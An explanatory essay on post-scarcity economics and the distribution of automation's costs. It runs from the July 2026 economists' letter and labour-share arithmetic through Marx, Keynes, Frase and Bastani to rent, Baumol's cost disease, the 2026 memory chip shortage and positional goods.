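# Post-scarcity economics and the transition to it: who bears the costs of automation

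## The economic ideas behind the question

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. It may make a society much richer while some of its members become poorer. Some writers imagine that the end point is post-scarcity, a state in which most goods take so little human labour to produce that everyone can have them. The question of who becomes poorer, and for how long, arises well before then.

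Suppose a freight company replaces its drivers with self-driving trucks. Shops pay less for deliveries, their customers pay slightly less for groceries, and the company's owners earn more. The drivers lose their jobs. One may find equally good work within a month, while another, aged 58 and living in a town with a single large employer, may never earn as much again. The café beside the depot loses its lunch trade, even though its own work hasn't been automated. The total gains may be far larger than the total losses, but that doesn't mean the drivers are compensated.

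### The economists' letter of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology executives published an open letter titled "We Must Act Now". Four economists organised it: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia (on leave at the AI company Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of the research organisation METR. According to their press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), sixteen of the signers were Nobel laureates.

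The letter's signers wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They named large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also asked these groups to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people. A machine complements a worker when it makes that worker's labour more valuable, as a scanner does when it helps a radiologist find smaller tumours. A machine that left the hospital with no need for the radiologist would be a substitute.

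The signers proposed no particular tax, benefit or law. *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (Axios, 2026) attributes the broad support to "tight and vague" wording. Within days the list had grown to nearly 2,000 names, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Some signers had a direct interest in the outcome. *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* (PYMNTS) counts ten affiliated with Anthropic and six with its competitor OpenAI.

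John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected to it because he thought the signers wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who did sign, argued that steering has to come first because AI companies are currently pursuing what amounts to a programme for pushing people out of meaningful work. Korinek worried about the pace of change, saying in the press release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years.

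A day after the letter appeared, Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, raised the matter of distribution in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026). He asked whether AI would give more people access to valuable skills and productive work or reinforce advantages that a smaller group already holds. Answering that question takes a handful of economic ideas, most of them simple but some easy to confuse with one another.

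### Scarcity, price and marginal cost

In the opening chapter of *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins complained that economists had reached "no unanimity" about what their subject was. He defined it as the study of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". The idea was not new, and his footnote to the sentence cites Carl Menger, Ludwig von Mises and other earlier writers, but his wording lasted. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, notes that the book often gets the credit for what is still the most widely used definition of economics.

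In Robbins's sense, scarcity exists when people have limited means that can be used in more than one way, so that choosing one use gives up another. This is different from poverty or a shortage in the shops. A surgeon's hour is scarce even in a very rich hospital, because an hour spent on one patient cannot be spent on the next. Sea air is as necessary as surgery, but it is not scarce to people on a beach, because one person's breathing leaves no less for anyone else. The definition applies whatever people want, so a portrait painter's hour is scarce in the same way as a surgeon's.

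Markets use prices to ration scarce things, and a price is usually related to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A bakery may pay $5,000 a month for its shop and oven, but one more loaf costs it perhaps a dollar in flour, power and a baker's time. A bakery that charges far more than that risks losing customers to a cheaper neighbour, so competition pushes the price down towards marginal cost. The price cannot stay at marginal cost for long, because the bakery still has to pay for its shop and oven.

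The difference is extreme for anything that people can copy. A studio might spend $100 million on a film and almost nothing on showing it to one more viewer. If the studio set its price equal to marginal cost, it would never recover the $100 million, so a marginal cost near zero does not by itself make a product free. When automation lowers the cost of making something, buyers gain only as much as the price falls, and someone on the seller's side keeps the rest of the saving.

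### Real wages, output per worker and capital

A real wage is how much a wage can buy. If pay rises by 5% and prices rise by 3%, the real wage rises by about 2%. The real wage can also rise when pay falls. If prices drop by 20%, a worker who takes a 10% pay cut can buy 12.5% more than before. People who expect automation to make nearly everyone better off often have something like this second case in mind.

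Adjusting pay for inflation can make a large difference. *Productivity and Costs* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that average hourly compensation, which includes employers' payments towards benefits as well as wages, rose by 4.5% in American businesses outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In real terms, after adjusting for consumer prices, it rose by 1.0%. Tenants whose rent has gone up much faster than other prices have done worse than even the real figure suggests.

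Output per worker, also called labour productivity, is total production divided by the number of workers. If ten people make 1,000 chairs a year, output per worker is 100 chairs. If a machine lets five people make the same 1,000 chairs, output per worker doubles, but it doesn't measure what happened to the five who left. A rise also doesn't mean that anyone is working harder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides output by hours instead of workers. It lists technology, investment, management and the skill and effort of the workforce among the causes of changes in its measure, which doesn't separate their effects.

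The chair-making machine is an example of capital, which means things people have made to produce other things, such as looms, warehouses, software and data centres. Capital earns income for its owner, even if someone else operates it. Land also earns income for its owner, though nobody made it. Many people live on both wages and income from what they own. A retired bus driver whose pension fund holds shares in a robot manufacturer is, to that extent, an owner of robots. A policy or technology that moves income from wages to profits may help her and hurt her daughter, who works for wages.

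### The labour share and labour income

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. If a country produces $100 billion of goods and services and its workers receive $60 billion, the labour share is 60%. Statisticians often calculate it for one sector at a time. The notes to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2025), a series in the Federal Reserve's public database, define it as the compensation paid in a sector divided by that sector's output in current dollars.

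Rearranging the definition gives an equation:

**labour income = labour share × total output**

Economists call an equation like this an identity because it is true by definition. It cannot explain why anything happened, but it helps distinguish a fall in workers' share of income from a fall in their income, which people tend to confuse. In both of the automated economies below, output has doubled and the labour share has fallen.

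| | Total output | Labour share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 billion | 60% | $60 billion |
| After, with a moderate fall in the share | $200 billion | 40% | $80 billion |
| After, with a steep fall in the share | $200 billion | 25% | $50 billion |

In the middle row, workers get a smaller share of a much larger total and are a third richer than before. In the bottom row, they are poorer than before, even though the country is twice as rich. Workers' share measures how they did compared with owners, while their income measures how they did compared with their own past. Workers break even at a share somewhere between 25% and 40%, and much of the argument over whether growth could pay for the losses is about whether an actual economy would end up above or below that point.

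Dividing both sides of the identity by the number of workers shows that average pay equals the labour share times output per worker. If output per worker grows by 2% and the labour share stays constant, average pay also grows by 2%. If the labour share shrinks, pay grows more slowly than output per worker, and if the share shrinks fast enough, pay falls.

The labour share can fall while real pay is falling or rising, and both happened in the United States in 2026. Bureau of Labor Statistics indexes imply that the labour share in the nonfarm business sector fell in the second quarter, when real hourly compensation fell at an annual rate of 1.9%. In the third quarter the share fell further, to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but real hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 1.1%.

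The gap between output and pay is easier to see over a longer period. Since 2017, output per hour has risen by 21.9% and real hourly compensation by 10.8%. The falling labour share accounts for about two thirds of the difference. The rest arises because the prices of the things workers buy have risen faster than the prices of the things businesses produce, so a given share of output now buys workers less. The second version of the identity holds exactly only when pay and output are measured in the same prices.

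The American labour share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), which charts the series from its start. By the 2010s it was mostly between 54% and 57%, so most of the fall came before the current generation of AI existed. The recent gains in productivity also came before it, according to Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon. His view is reported in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), under a headline that places the record low before the AI boom began. On this evidence, the labour share was already low when AI arrived, so its low level does not measure AI's effect.

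The series covers only about three quarters of the American economy, leaving out government, non-profit organisations and farms. It also relies on a guess about how much of self-employed people's income comes from their labour. A plumber with her own van earns partly from her labour and partly from the van, and no record separates the two, so the statisticians assume that her labour earns her the same per hour as employees in her sector.

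### Averages and the people behind them

An average divides a total equally, regardless of what each person received, so it can rise even when some people lose everything. For example, if nine workers' pay rises from $100 a day to $120 and a tenth worker's pay falls from $100 to nothing, average pay rises by 8%.

The same is true of averages over time. If wages stagnate for thirty years and then double, the average for the century may look excellent, but a weaver who died in the twenty-ninth year never earned the higher wage.

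The American job market of 2026 may be an example. Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP follow 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'We are driving in the fog'* that the job market as a whole looked calm that July, but the number of workers aged 22 to 25 was shrinking by more than 4% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarised a larger set of data similarly, reporting no widespread displacement but a growing gap in employment for the young.

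How reliable the finding is depends partly on what "exposed" means. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure to AI. Some record what workers already use AI for, and others estimate what it could do in principle. Slok found that the measures disagreed most about the jobs usually called endangered, such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer. A count of jobs also leaves out what happened to the people. A 23-year-old whom no software company hired may be teaching, back at university or out of work, and her losses would be very different in each case.

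## What post-scarcity means and where the idea came from

People who think the losses from automation are temporary usually have some idea of what will follow, and many call it post-scarcity. The word has at least four meanings, and writers often switch between them. A driver who loses his job during the transition would do well in some of the futures they describe and badly in others.

### Four meanings of one word

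In its most literal sense, post-scarcity means that all goods are so plentiful that nobody could charge for them. A more modest meaning is that a society can meet everyone's basic needs with little work. Food and housing might still cost money, but a few hours' work a week would pay for them. Other writers mean that production no longer needs human labour, which leaves open who gets the products. Others mean that a society has chosen to distribute goods without payment, which even a fairly poor country can do for some goods.

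Recorded music is abundant in some senses but not others. A song costs almost nothing to copy, yet most listeners pay a subscription or sit through advertisements. Copying it takes no labour, although writing and singing it usually did. Songs also don't meet basic needs such as food and shelter, however cheap they become.

Tap water meets a basic need, and a household in a rich country can earn enough to pay its water bill in a few hours a month. But the pipes and treatment plants still need workers. England and Ireland use the same technology, but English households pay for their water, while most Irish households on the public supply pay nothing directly because the state covers the cost from taxes. A service can also be free to the user and still be scarce. Patients pay nothing for an operation in Britain's National Health Service, but they have to wait because surgeons' time is limited.

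The television series *Star Trek* is a purer case, because all four meanings hold at once for ordinary objects. Its characters have replicators, machines that make almost any object on demand, and apparently unlimited energy to run them. Grech and Grech (2015), in *Star Trek's Federation*, interpret this society as the kind of utopia the economist John Maynard Keynes had in mind.

*Anti-Star Trek* (Frase, 2010) describes a society that has Star Trek's replicators but different laws. People can only get a replicator under licence, and they owe a fee to the owner of the design each time they make something, such as a cup of tea. Production still needs no labour, but goods have prices again, and people who cannot sell their labour have trouble paying them.

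In Damon Knight's novel *A for Anything*, first published in 1959 as *The People Maker*, an anonymous inventor posts hundreds of people a device called the Gismo, which can duplicate anything, including another Gismo. Civil society collapses almost at once. Since goods are free to anyone with a Gismo, the only thing left worth owning is other people's labour. By 2149 a small elite lives in fortified estates, served by slaves it copies with the Gismo. A reader of Frase's essay pointed out that George O. Smith had noticed the underlying problem in a 1945 story: a replicator can make gold bricks, but someone with appendicitis still needs a doctor.

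| | Goods have no price | Basic needs take little work | Production needs no labour | Society gives goods out without payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | Rarely | No | For copying only | Sometimes |
| Tap water | Rarely | Yes, for this one need | No | In some countries |
| Replicator in *Star Trek* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replicator with licence fees | No | Only for people who can pay | Yes, for objects | No |
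| Duplicator in *A for Anything* | Yes, for objects | Only for the elite | Yes, for objects | No |

The usual definition of post-scarcity allows for prices and some work, but it makes the demanding requirement that everyone can have most goods. The societies with the licensed replicator and the Gismo don't meet that requirement, even though their machines are as productive as machines could be.

### Machinery and free time

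Much of the modern idea goes back to a few pages of notes that Karl Marx made in 1857 and 1858, now known as the "Fragment on Machines". They had little influence for a century. The notebooks containing them did not appear in German until 1939 or in English until 1973 (Bastani, 2020, *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*).

Marx (1973 translation) begins by distinguishing tools from machines. A tool depends on the skill of the worker using it, but in an automated factory the skill is built into the machine. The worker keeps the machine supplied and prevents interruptions, as a "watchman and regulator" standing beside the process. Output then depends less on how many hours people work than on the state of science and how well industry applies it. At that point, Marx argues, hours of labour stop being a sensible measure of wealth.

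But Marx did not think workers would get the time saved. A factory owner buys a machine to get more output from each hour of labour, then keeps the workers there for as many hours as before to make more goods. Marx wrote that capital reduces the labour in each object to a minimum "quite unintentionally". He saw a contradiction in this because capitalism shrinks the need for labour while depending on labour for its profits. He expected the contradiction to destroy capitalism, after which society could cut necessary labour to a minimum and leave everyone time for art and science. He quoted with approval an 1821 pamphlet that called a nation truly wealthy when its people worked six hours a day instead of twelve.

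This is post-scarcity in the sense that needs are met with little work. Some labour remains, which Marx calls "indispensable but subordinate". The sense in which goods are free comes from a different text, the "Critique of the Gotha Program", where he imagined a later stage of communism that would give to each "according to his needs".

Marx argued that automation harms workers during the transition. Employers divide a craft into simple, repetitive steps until a machine can do each one. The worker's skill then loses its value, which Marx said was why workers fought against machinery. His remedy was to change who owns the machines, since a machine remains just as useful after it "ceases to be capital".

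Scholars disagree about how much weight to give the notes. *Marx against Marx* argues that their view of labour and value is too narrow and inconsistent with the main body of Marx's thought. His prediction of collapse has also proved less accurate than his description of the factory. A modern chemical plant runs with a few people watching screens, and its owners still make profits.

### The forecasts of 1930

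Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted a similar outcome without a revolution. He first gave the essay as a talk in 1928, to audiences that included a school society at Winchester College, and expanded it into a lecture in June 1930, when the world was in a depression. He told his audience that they were mistaking growing pains for old age.

His argument rested on compound growth. He thought the ordinary person's standard of living had at best doubled in the roughly four thousand years before 1700. Then capital began to accumulate and technology to improve, and the standard of living in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold. If capital grew by 2% a year, it would increase about seven and a half times in a century. He expected farming, mining and manufacturing to need only a quarter of the usual human effort within his listeners' lifetimes.

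From this he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires modest growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He also concluded that the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or "within sight of solution" by then if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The world has since had the largest war in its history, and its population has roughly quadrupled.

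The conclusion depends on distinguishing absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours. Keynes accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, but he thought people would satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energy on other things.

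In this part of the essay, Keynes proposes the fifteen-hour week as a way to share out the remaining work as widely as possible, not as an estimate of how much work production would require from each person. He thought the habit of working was so deep that most people would be unhappy without any work, and that three hours a day would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". He was worried about boredom, having looked at the idle rich of his day and found the outlook "very depressing".

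The essay also gave technological unemployment its best-known definition, as unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2014) points out that Keynes distinguished it from the unemployment caused by slumps, the subject of his later and more famous work. He called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment" but did not say how long it might last.

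Keynes estimated that the "waste and confusion" of the transition and of bad monetary policy together cost Britain no more than 7.5% of its national income, and that growth had made up for the loss within five or six years. He was comparing national averages. A shipyard worker who had been unemployed since 1925 had lost most of his wage, and growth elsewhere in the economy did not return it to him. Keynes expected "larger and larger classes and groups of people" to escape gradually from want, but his essay does not explain how this worker would share in the gains.

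### Why the working week stayed long

The hundred years end in 2030, and the income forecast has been largely accurate so far. Output per person in Britain is now roughly four to five times what it was in 1930, at the bottom of the forecast range. The United States is near the top, at six to eight times its 1930 level, depending on how statisticians adjust for prices.

The working week is still much longer than the predicted fifteen hours. In 1930 a full-time week was usually between 44 and 48 hours. Today the average job takes about 34 hours a week in American private business and about 32 in Britain, counting part-time jobs. The week has shortened by between a quarter and a third, but reaching fifteen hours required a cut of two thirds. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls the prediction "far off the mark", which is fair about working hours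 but not about income.

Meeting one forecast also makes the other harder to meet, because a society can take higher productivity as more goods or as more free time. If the working week falls from 45 hours to 15 and the same share of people work, output per hour must rise twelvefold for income to rise fourfold, and twenty-fourfold for income to rise eightfold. That takes growth of between 2.5% and 3.2% a year for a century, which neither Britain nor the United States has achieved. Even so, the countries that did grow took far more of the gain as goods than Keynes expected.

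One explanation is that Keynes underestimated people's wants. Relative needs rise with everyone's income, so a family that wants a house near a good school is bidding against neighbours who have also become richer. People also have wants that nobody could have had in 1930, such as air travel and hip replacements. Economists add that higher hourly pay lets people afford more time off, but also means they give up more pay for each hour they take.

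Another explanation is that workers never had the choice. Few employers offer a fifteen-hour job at the same hourly pay and prospects as a full-time one. Bastani cites a 1987 US National Academy of Sciences report that found that when technology reduces the labour needed for each product, growth in total output generally more than makes up for it. The report presented this as good news because it preserved jobs. Bastani sees it as the pattern Marx described, in which people work as long as before and make more things. Frase, in *Four Futures*, also blames the labour movement for retreating from its old demand for shorter hours.

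The distribution of income also matters, because American pay has grown more slowly than output. A cleaner whose pay has barely risen cannot afford to work only three hours a day, even if the country has become much richer.

Comparing countries helps to weigh these explanations. The average German worker puts in about 1,350 hours a year and the average American about 1,800, although the two countries have much the same technology. More part-time work, longer holidays and stronger unions in Germany each account for some of the gap. Insatiable wants may explain why no rich country is close to a fifteen-hour week, but they do not explain this gap unless Germans want much less than Americans do. Weekly figures also miss the leisure that people have gained by spending more years in education and retirement.

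### Abundance and ownership

By the time the American anarchist Murray Bookchin wrote *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), the question had shifted from whether machines could produce enough to who would control them. Bookchin held that technology had already brought humanity to the "threshold" of post-scarcity, with machines that could make other machines. He wrote that using the word to mean a large supply of goods was as absurd as regarding a living organism as a large quantity of chemicals.

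Bookchin's definition of scarcity included the social arrangements that make people insecure, so a society with plenty of goods but insecure tenants would not count as post-scarcity. The society he wanted would abolish private property, distribute goods by need, rotate work and sharply reduce working time. He believed that material scarcity had provided the historical justification for property, class and the state, and that they would lose this justification once scarcity ended.

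But an institution can outlast its justification if the people who benefit from it are strong enough to keep it. The slave-owners of *A for Anything* have no material need for a hierarchy and defend it anyway. Frase built his four futures around this possibility. He assumed that machines could do all the work, then varied whether energy and raw materials are plentiful and whether people live as equals or under an elite.

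| | Abundant resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Communism: people take what they want and work because they enjoy it | Socialism: everyone receives an allowance of energy and materials, and a plan limits the total |
| **Hierarchy** | Rentism: owners of designs charge a fee for every copy | Exterminism: the rich wall themselves off from people whose labour they no longer need, or kill them |

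Labour is unnecessary in all four boxes, so ending the need for work determines little by itself about how people would live. In the top row, people who lose their jobs keep their access to goods. In the bottom row, the elite depended on wage earners only for their labour and no longer need it. Frase presents the four as simplified extremes, and real societies would fall somewhere in between.

Rentism is the economy of the licensed replicator, which he worked out in some detail. A few people would still have jobs as designers, lawyers, advertisers and guards, but machines could take over much of that work too. The owners would then run short of paying customers. They might all gain from a tax that gave customers money to spend, yet each would prefer the others to pay it. He also asked why owners of replicators would want customers at all. Perhaps no owner would hold enough licences to live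 on, so each would need income to pay the others. Or perhaps they would want money for the power it gives them over other people.

In reply to the original essay, *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?* on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, notes that the hellish society has the same replicators and energy as the admired one. There is a case for some of the fees, because someone has to design the tea, and a designer who cannot charge for copies has to make a living another way. That justifies paying designers, but it does not settle how long a licence should last or what should happen to people who cannot afford one.

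Bastani, a British writer, is more hopeful. His book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* argues that information, labour, energy and resources are all becoming permanently cheaper. When they are cheap enough, he expects the line between useful and beautiful things to disappear, because everyone will be able to have both. This is the luxury in his title, and he writes that "Communism is luxurious – or it isn't communism."

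He also argues that production for profit "begins to malfunction" when supply becomes extreme. A critic in UnHerd replies that industrial capitalism has been making scarce goods plentiful for two centuries, with lighting as the classic example. History supports the critic on ordinary goods. A light bulb still costs something to make, so a manufacturer can sell it cheaply at a profit. Things that cost nothing to copy are harder to sell at a profit, but copyright has kept the music industry profitable, so extreme supply can lead to licence fees as easily as to communism. The book therefore needs to explain how a society would get from capitalism to communism, but as Featherstone points out in *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, it has no theory of power or class struggle with which to do so.

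### The promises of AI company leaders

The idea has since moved from radical politics to technology executives. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but thought the world would get richer so quickly that it could consider policies it had never been able to afford. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of "radical abundance".

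Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has promised the most. In December 2025 he wrote on X that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money", because there would be "universal high income". A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted that there would be enough robots to "saturate all human needs".

These statements claim that machines will produce a great deal with little labour and that everyone will receive a high income. The first claim is a forecast about technology, while the second depends on who owns the machines and what governments make the owners pay. OpenAI's charter defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Korinek said in a lecture on transformative AI that if the company succeeds, "labor is toast". He also cited a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could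 eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

Korinek dislikes the term post-scarcity and prefers "material abundance". He explained that economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero, and even very cheap resources have a price. He asked his audience to imagine telling people in 1800 that their descendants would be twenty times richer. They would have found it inconceivable and might well have called it the end of scarcity. Their descendants in rich countries now have that wealth, but many still worry about paying rent.

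The objection is partly about vocabulary, and he doesn't mind people using the word to mean a much richer economy. But it also shows that a promise of cheap goods leaves out income. Altman once suggested that the price of everything could halve every two years, which Korinek translates into economic growth of about 41% a year. How much a person gains from that depends on how their income changes over the same period. If prices fell by 90% and a truck driver's income fell by 95%, the driver could buy half as much as before.

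## What stays scarce when machines do most of the work

The example of the truck driver whose income falls faster than prices is simplified, because it assumes all prices fall together. Automation lowers the cost of some things much more than others. A robot factory might sell a sofa for a tenth of the old price, but it cannot make another flat beside the park. Even if the rent on a flat there stays the same in dollars, a month's rent would now buy ten times as many sofas as before. Economists call this a change in relative prices, and it benefits whoever owns the flat.

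### Baumol's cost disease

Labour can become relatively expensive in the same way. In the 1960s the American economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres kept getting more expensive to run. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as when it was written, while a factory worker produces more every year. Orchestras still have to raise pay roughly in line with wages elsewhere to keep their musicians. Economists call this rise in relative cost Baumol's cost disease.

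An imaginary economy has 100 hours of labour, and each hour produces either one shirt or one haircut. Workers can change trades, so both trades pay $20 an hour, and competition keeps prices equal to labour costs. Customers always want equal numbers of shirts and haircuts. Better sewing machines then double the number of shirts a worker can make in an hour, and later double it again. The example ignores the cost of the machines.

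| | At first | After one doubling | After two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts made in an hour | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Haircuts given in an hour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a shirt | $20 | $10 | $5 |
| Price of a haircut | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Total production | 50 of each | 67 of each | 80 of each |
| Share of spending on haircuts | 50% | 67% | 80% |

A haircut used to cost as much as one shirt and now costs as much as four. If the wage had doubled to $40 after the first improvement, shirts would have stayed at $20 and haircuts would have risen to $40. Customers usually see the cost disease this way, but the relative price is the same whether wages rise or shirt prices fall.

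After shirt output per hour has doubled twice, the barber's hourly pay buys 60% more shirts and haircuts than at first, even though she cuts hair no faster. Whether haircuts take a rising share of spending depends on what customers want. If customers always spent half their money on shirts and half on haircuts, they would respond to the first doubling by buying twice as many shirts.

People change what they buy as they get richer. About 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, partly because people can only eat so much. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter.

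In the example, the barber's pay goes up because shirt factories still need workers and compete with barbershops for them. If shirt making were fully automated, the factories would have no reason to bid for her. Her pay would then depend on how much people with money spent on haircuts and how many former shirt makers had taken up hairdressing.

### Land and the household budget

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its current use. Land is the clearest example, because a plot beside a busy station would still be there if its owner earned nothing from it. Suppose a landlord charges $1,500 a month for a flat and needs $700 to cover the building and its upkeep. The other $800 is economic rent, which the tenant pays for the location.

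Automation can increase land rent even when it makes building cheaper. If a flat sells for $500,000 and costs $300,000 to build, a developer can pay up to $200,000 for the plot. If robots cut the building cost to $200,000 but the city allows no additional homes, buyers still compete for the same number of flats and still pay $500,000. Developers then bid the plot up to $300,000, and the landowner receives the whole saving. If the city allowed more homes, the price of flats would fall and buyers would get some of the saving.

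Rising rents can outweigh a large fall in the price of goods. The table shows the monthly budgets of a hospital porter and an accountant who both rent. Their pay stays flat while manufactured goods become 80% cheaper and rents rise by 40%.

| | Porter | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Rent | $900 | $1,400 |
| Manufactured goods | $300 | $1,000 |
| Everything else | $800 | $1,600 |
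| Saving on manufactured goods | $240 | $800 |
| Increase in rent | $360 | $560 |
| Result | $120 short | $240 to spare |

The porter can no longer afford what she used to buy, while the accountant can afford it with money left over. The rent increase that exactly cancels the saving is:

**break-even rent increase = 80% × spending on manufactured goods ÷ rent**

A rent increase of 27% would cancel the porter's saving on cheaper goods, and one of 57% would cancel the accountant's. The porter might make up part of her shortfall by moving somewhere smaller and buying more of the cheap goods, so her rent would have to rise by somewhat more than 27% to leave her worse off. The two tenants' combined cost of living falls by 2%, although the porter's rises by 6%. A neighbour who owns her flat outright keeps the full saving on goods, and the porter's landlord collects an extra $360 in rent.

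Cheap goods can push rents up, since tenants who save money on them can bid more for the same flats. But technology can also hold rents down. Self-driving cars could make long commutes more bearable and reduce what people will pay to live in the centre. Farmers now grow far more food on each acre, which has limited what the owners of farmland can charge.

### Energy, materials and computing power

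Nobody can make more mineral or oil deposits, just as nobody can make more land, but people can look for new deposits or use something else. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, lists natural resources among the things that could account for a growing share of income in an automated economy. So far their share is small, with mining at 1.2% of American GDP. Trammell points out that people have moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and solar energy as each became worth developing.

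His example of oil shows that something can become more plentiful and still take a larger share of spending. Oil was once mainly a lamp fuel. As production grew a thousandfold, people found uses for it in cars, jet engines and plastics, and its share of GDP went up.

Computing power may be starting to become scarce, like oil. For decades, chips improved so quickly that the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, and the share of the economy spent on it declined. Dwarkesh Patel said in an interview with Trammell and Imas that an H100, a chip used to run AI models, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago. Better chips have since come out, but better AI models have made an hour on the old one more valuable. Anyone who bought H100s at the earlier price is collecting economic rent. This rent should shrink once manufacturers have built enough new chips, unlike the rent on city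 land, but a chip factory takes years to build.

### The memory chip shortage of 2026

Phone buyers are already paying for this delay. AI data centres need large amounts of memory, as do phones and laptops. In December 2026 the market research firm IDC estimated that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available capacity for the main types of memory chip. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), published by Android Authority, reports that IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and shipments to fall by 14%. In 2027 it expects the price to rise by another 16.5%, to $682, and shipments to fall by 12.6%.

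The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more a given phone costs. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) gives the example of a shop that sells equal numbers of $150 and $450 phones. If the cheaper phone runs out, the average price rises from $300 to $450, even though neither phone's price has changed. The real market is shifting in a similar way, and IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. iClarified's *Existing Smartphone Prices Rise 15% in 2026 as Memory Costs Drive Hikes* (2026) reports that prices had risen by about 15% for models already on sale and by 25% for new models.

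The drop in cheap phone sales is also a loss, mostly for people with little money. In August, IDC analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) reported in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that memory costs had risen by over 300% in a year. Manufacturers of the cheapest phones had almost no profit margin to absorb the increase. Sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter, while buyers of expensive phones in rich countries could often spread the cost with interest-free credit. Consumers "are starting to pay the AI bill", as Jeronimo put it, whether or not they use AI.

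Much of the money goes to the owners of memory-chip factories. The Korean manufacturer SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). That was 80% of its revenue, and its reported growth rates imply a margin of about 47% a year earlier. The company was willing to run its factories at the lower margin, so most of the increase is economic rent. It plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year.

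High profits also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which usually ends this kind of shortage. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, though it sells chips under long-term contracts and so benefits when customers expect scarcity. A family that needs a phone this winter cannot wait two to four years for the shortage to end.

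### Patents and copyright

A patent can keep a product scarce even when machines could make plenty of it. Suppose a drug costs $40 a dose to make and automation cuts the cost to $10. Competing manufacturers would lower the price to about $10, but a patent holder has no competitors and charges whatever earns the most profit.

The result depends on how patients respond to the price. If sales decline in a straight line as the price rises and reach zero at $100, the most profitable price is halfway between the cost of a dose and $100, so it falls from $70 to $55. Patients receive half of the $30 saving. The company's profit on each dose rises from $30 to $45, and it sells 50% more doses.

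A patent normally expires after 20 years, while copyright lasts for decades after an author's death. Rivals can weaken a monopoly sooner by inventing substitutes. Trammell notes that Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although the company alone decides how much of it to make. The owners of any one design may therefore lose ground as an economy grows, but design owners as a group may still do well if inventors keep producing new designs.

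### Positional goods

A legislature could change patent law, but no law or machine could put every student in the top tenth of the class. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods. People value them for their rank or exclusiveness, so more production cannot give them to everyone. Many of the wants that Keynes called relative needs are for positional goods.

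Hirsch argued that growth would disappoint people because they increasingly spend their extra income competing for such goods. In one of his main examples, a student can improve her chances of getting a sought-after job by taking another degree, but if all her rivals do the same, employers start asking for the extra degree. The students have then all spent more time and money competing for the same number of jobs.

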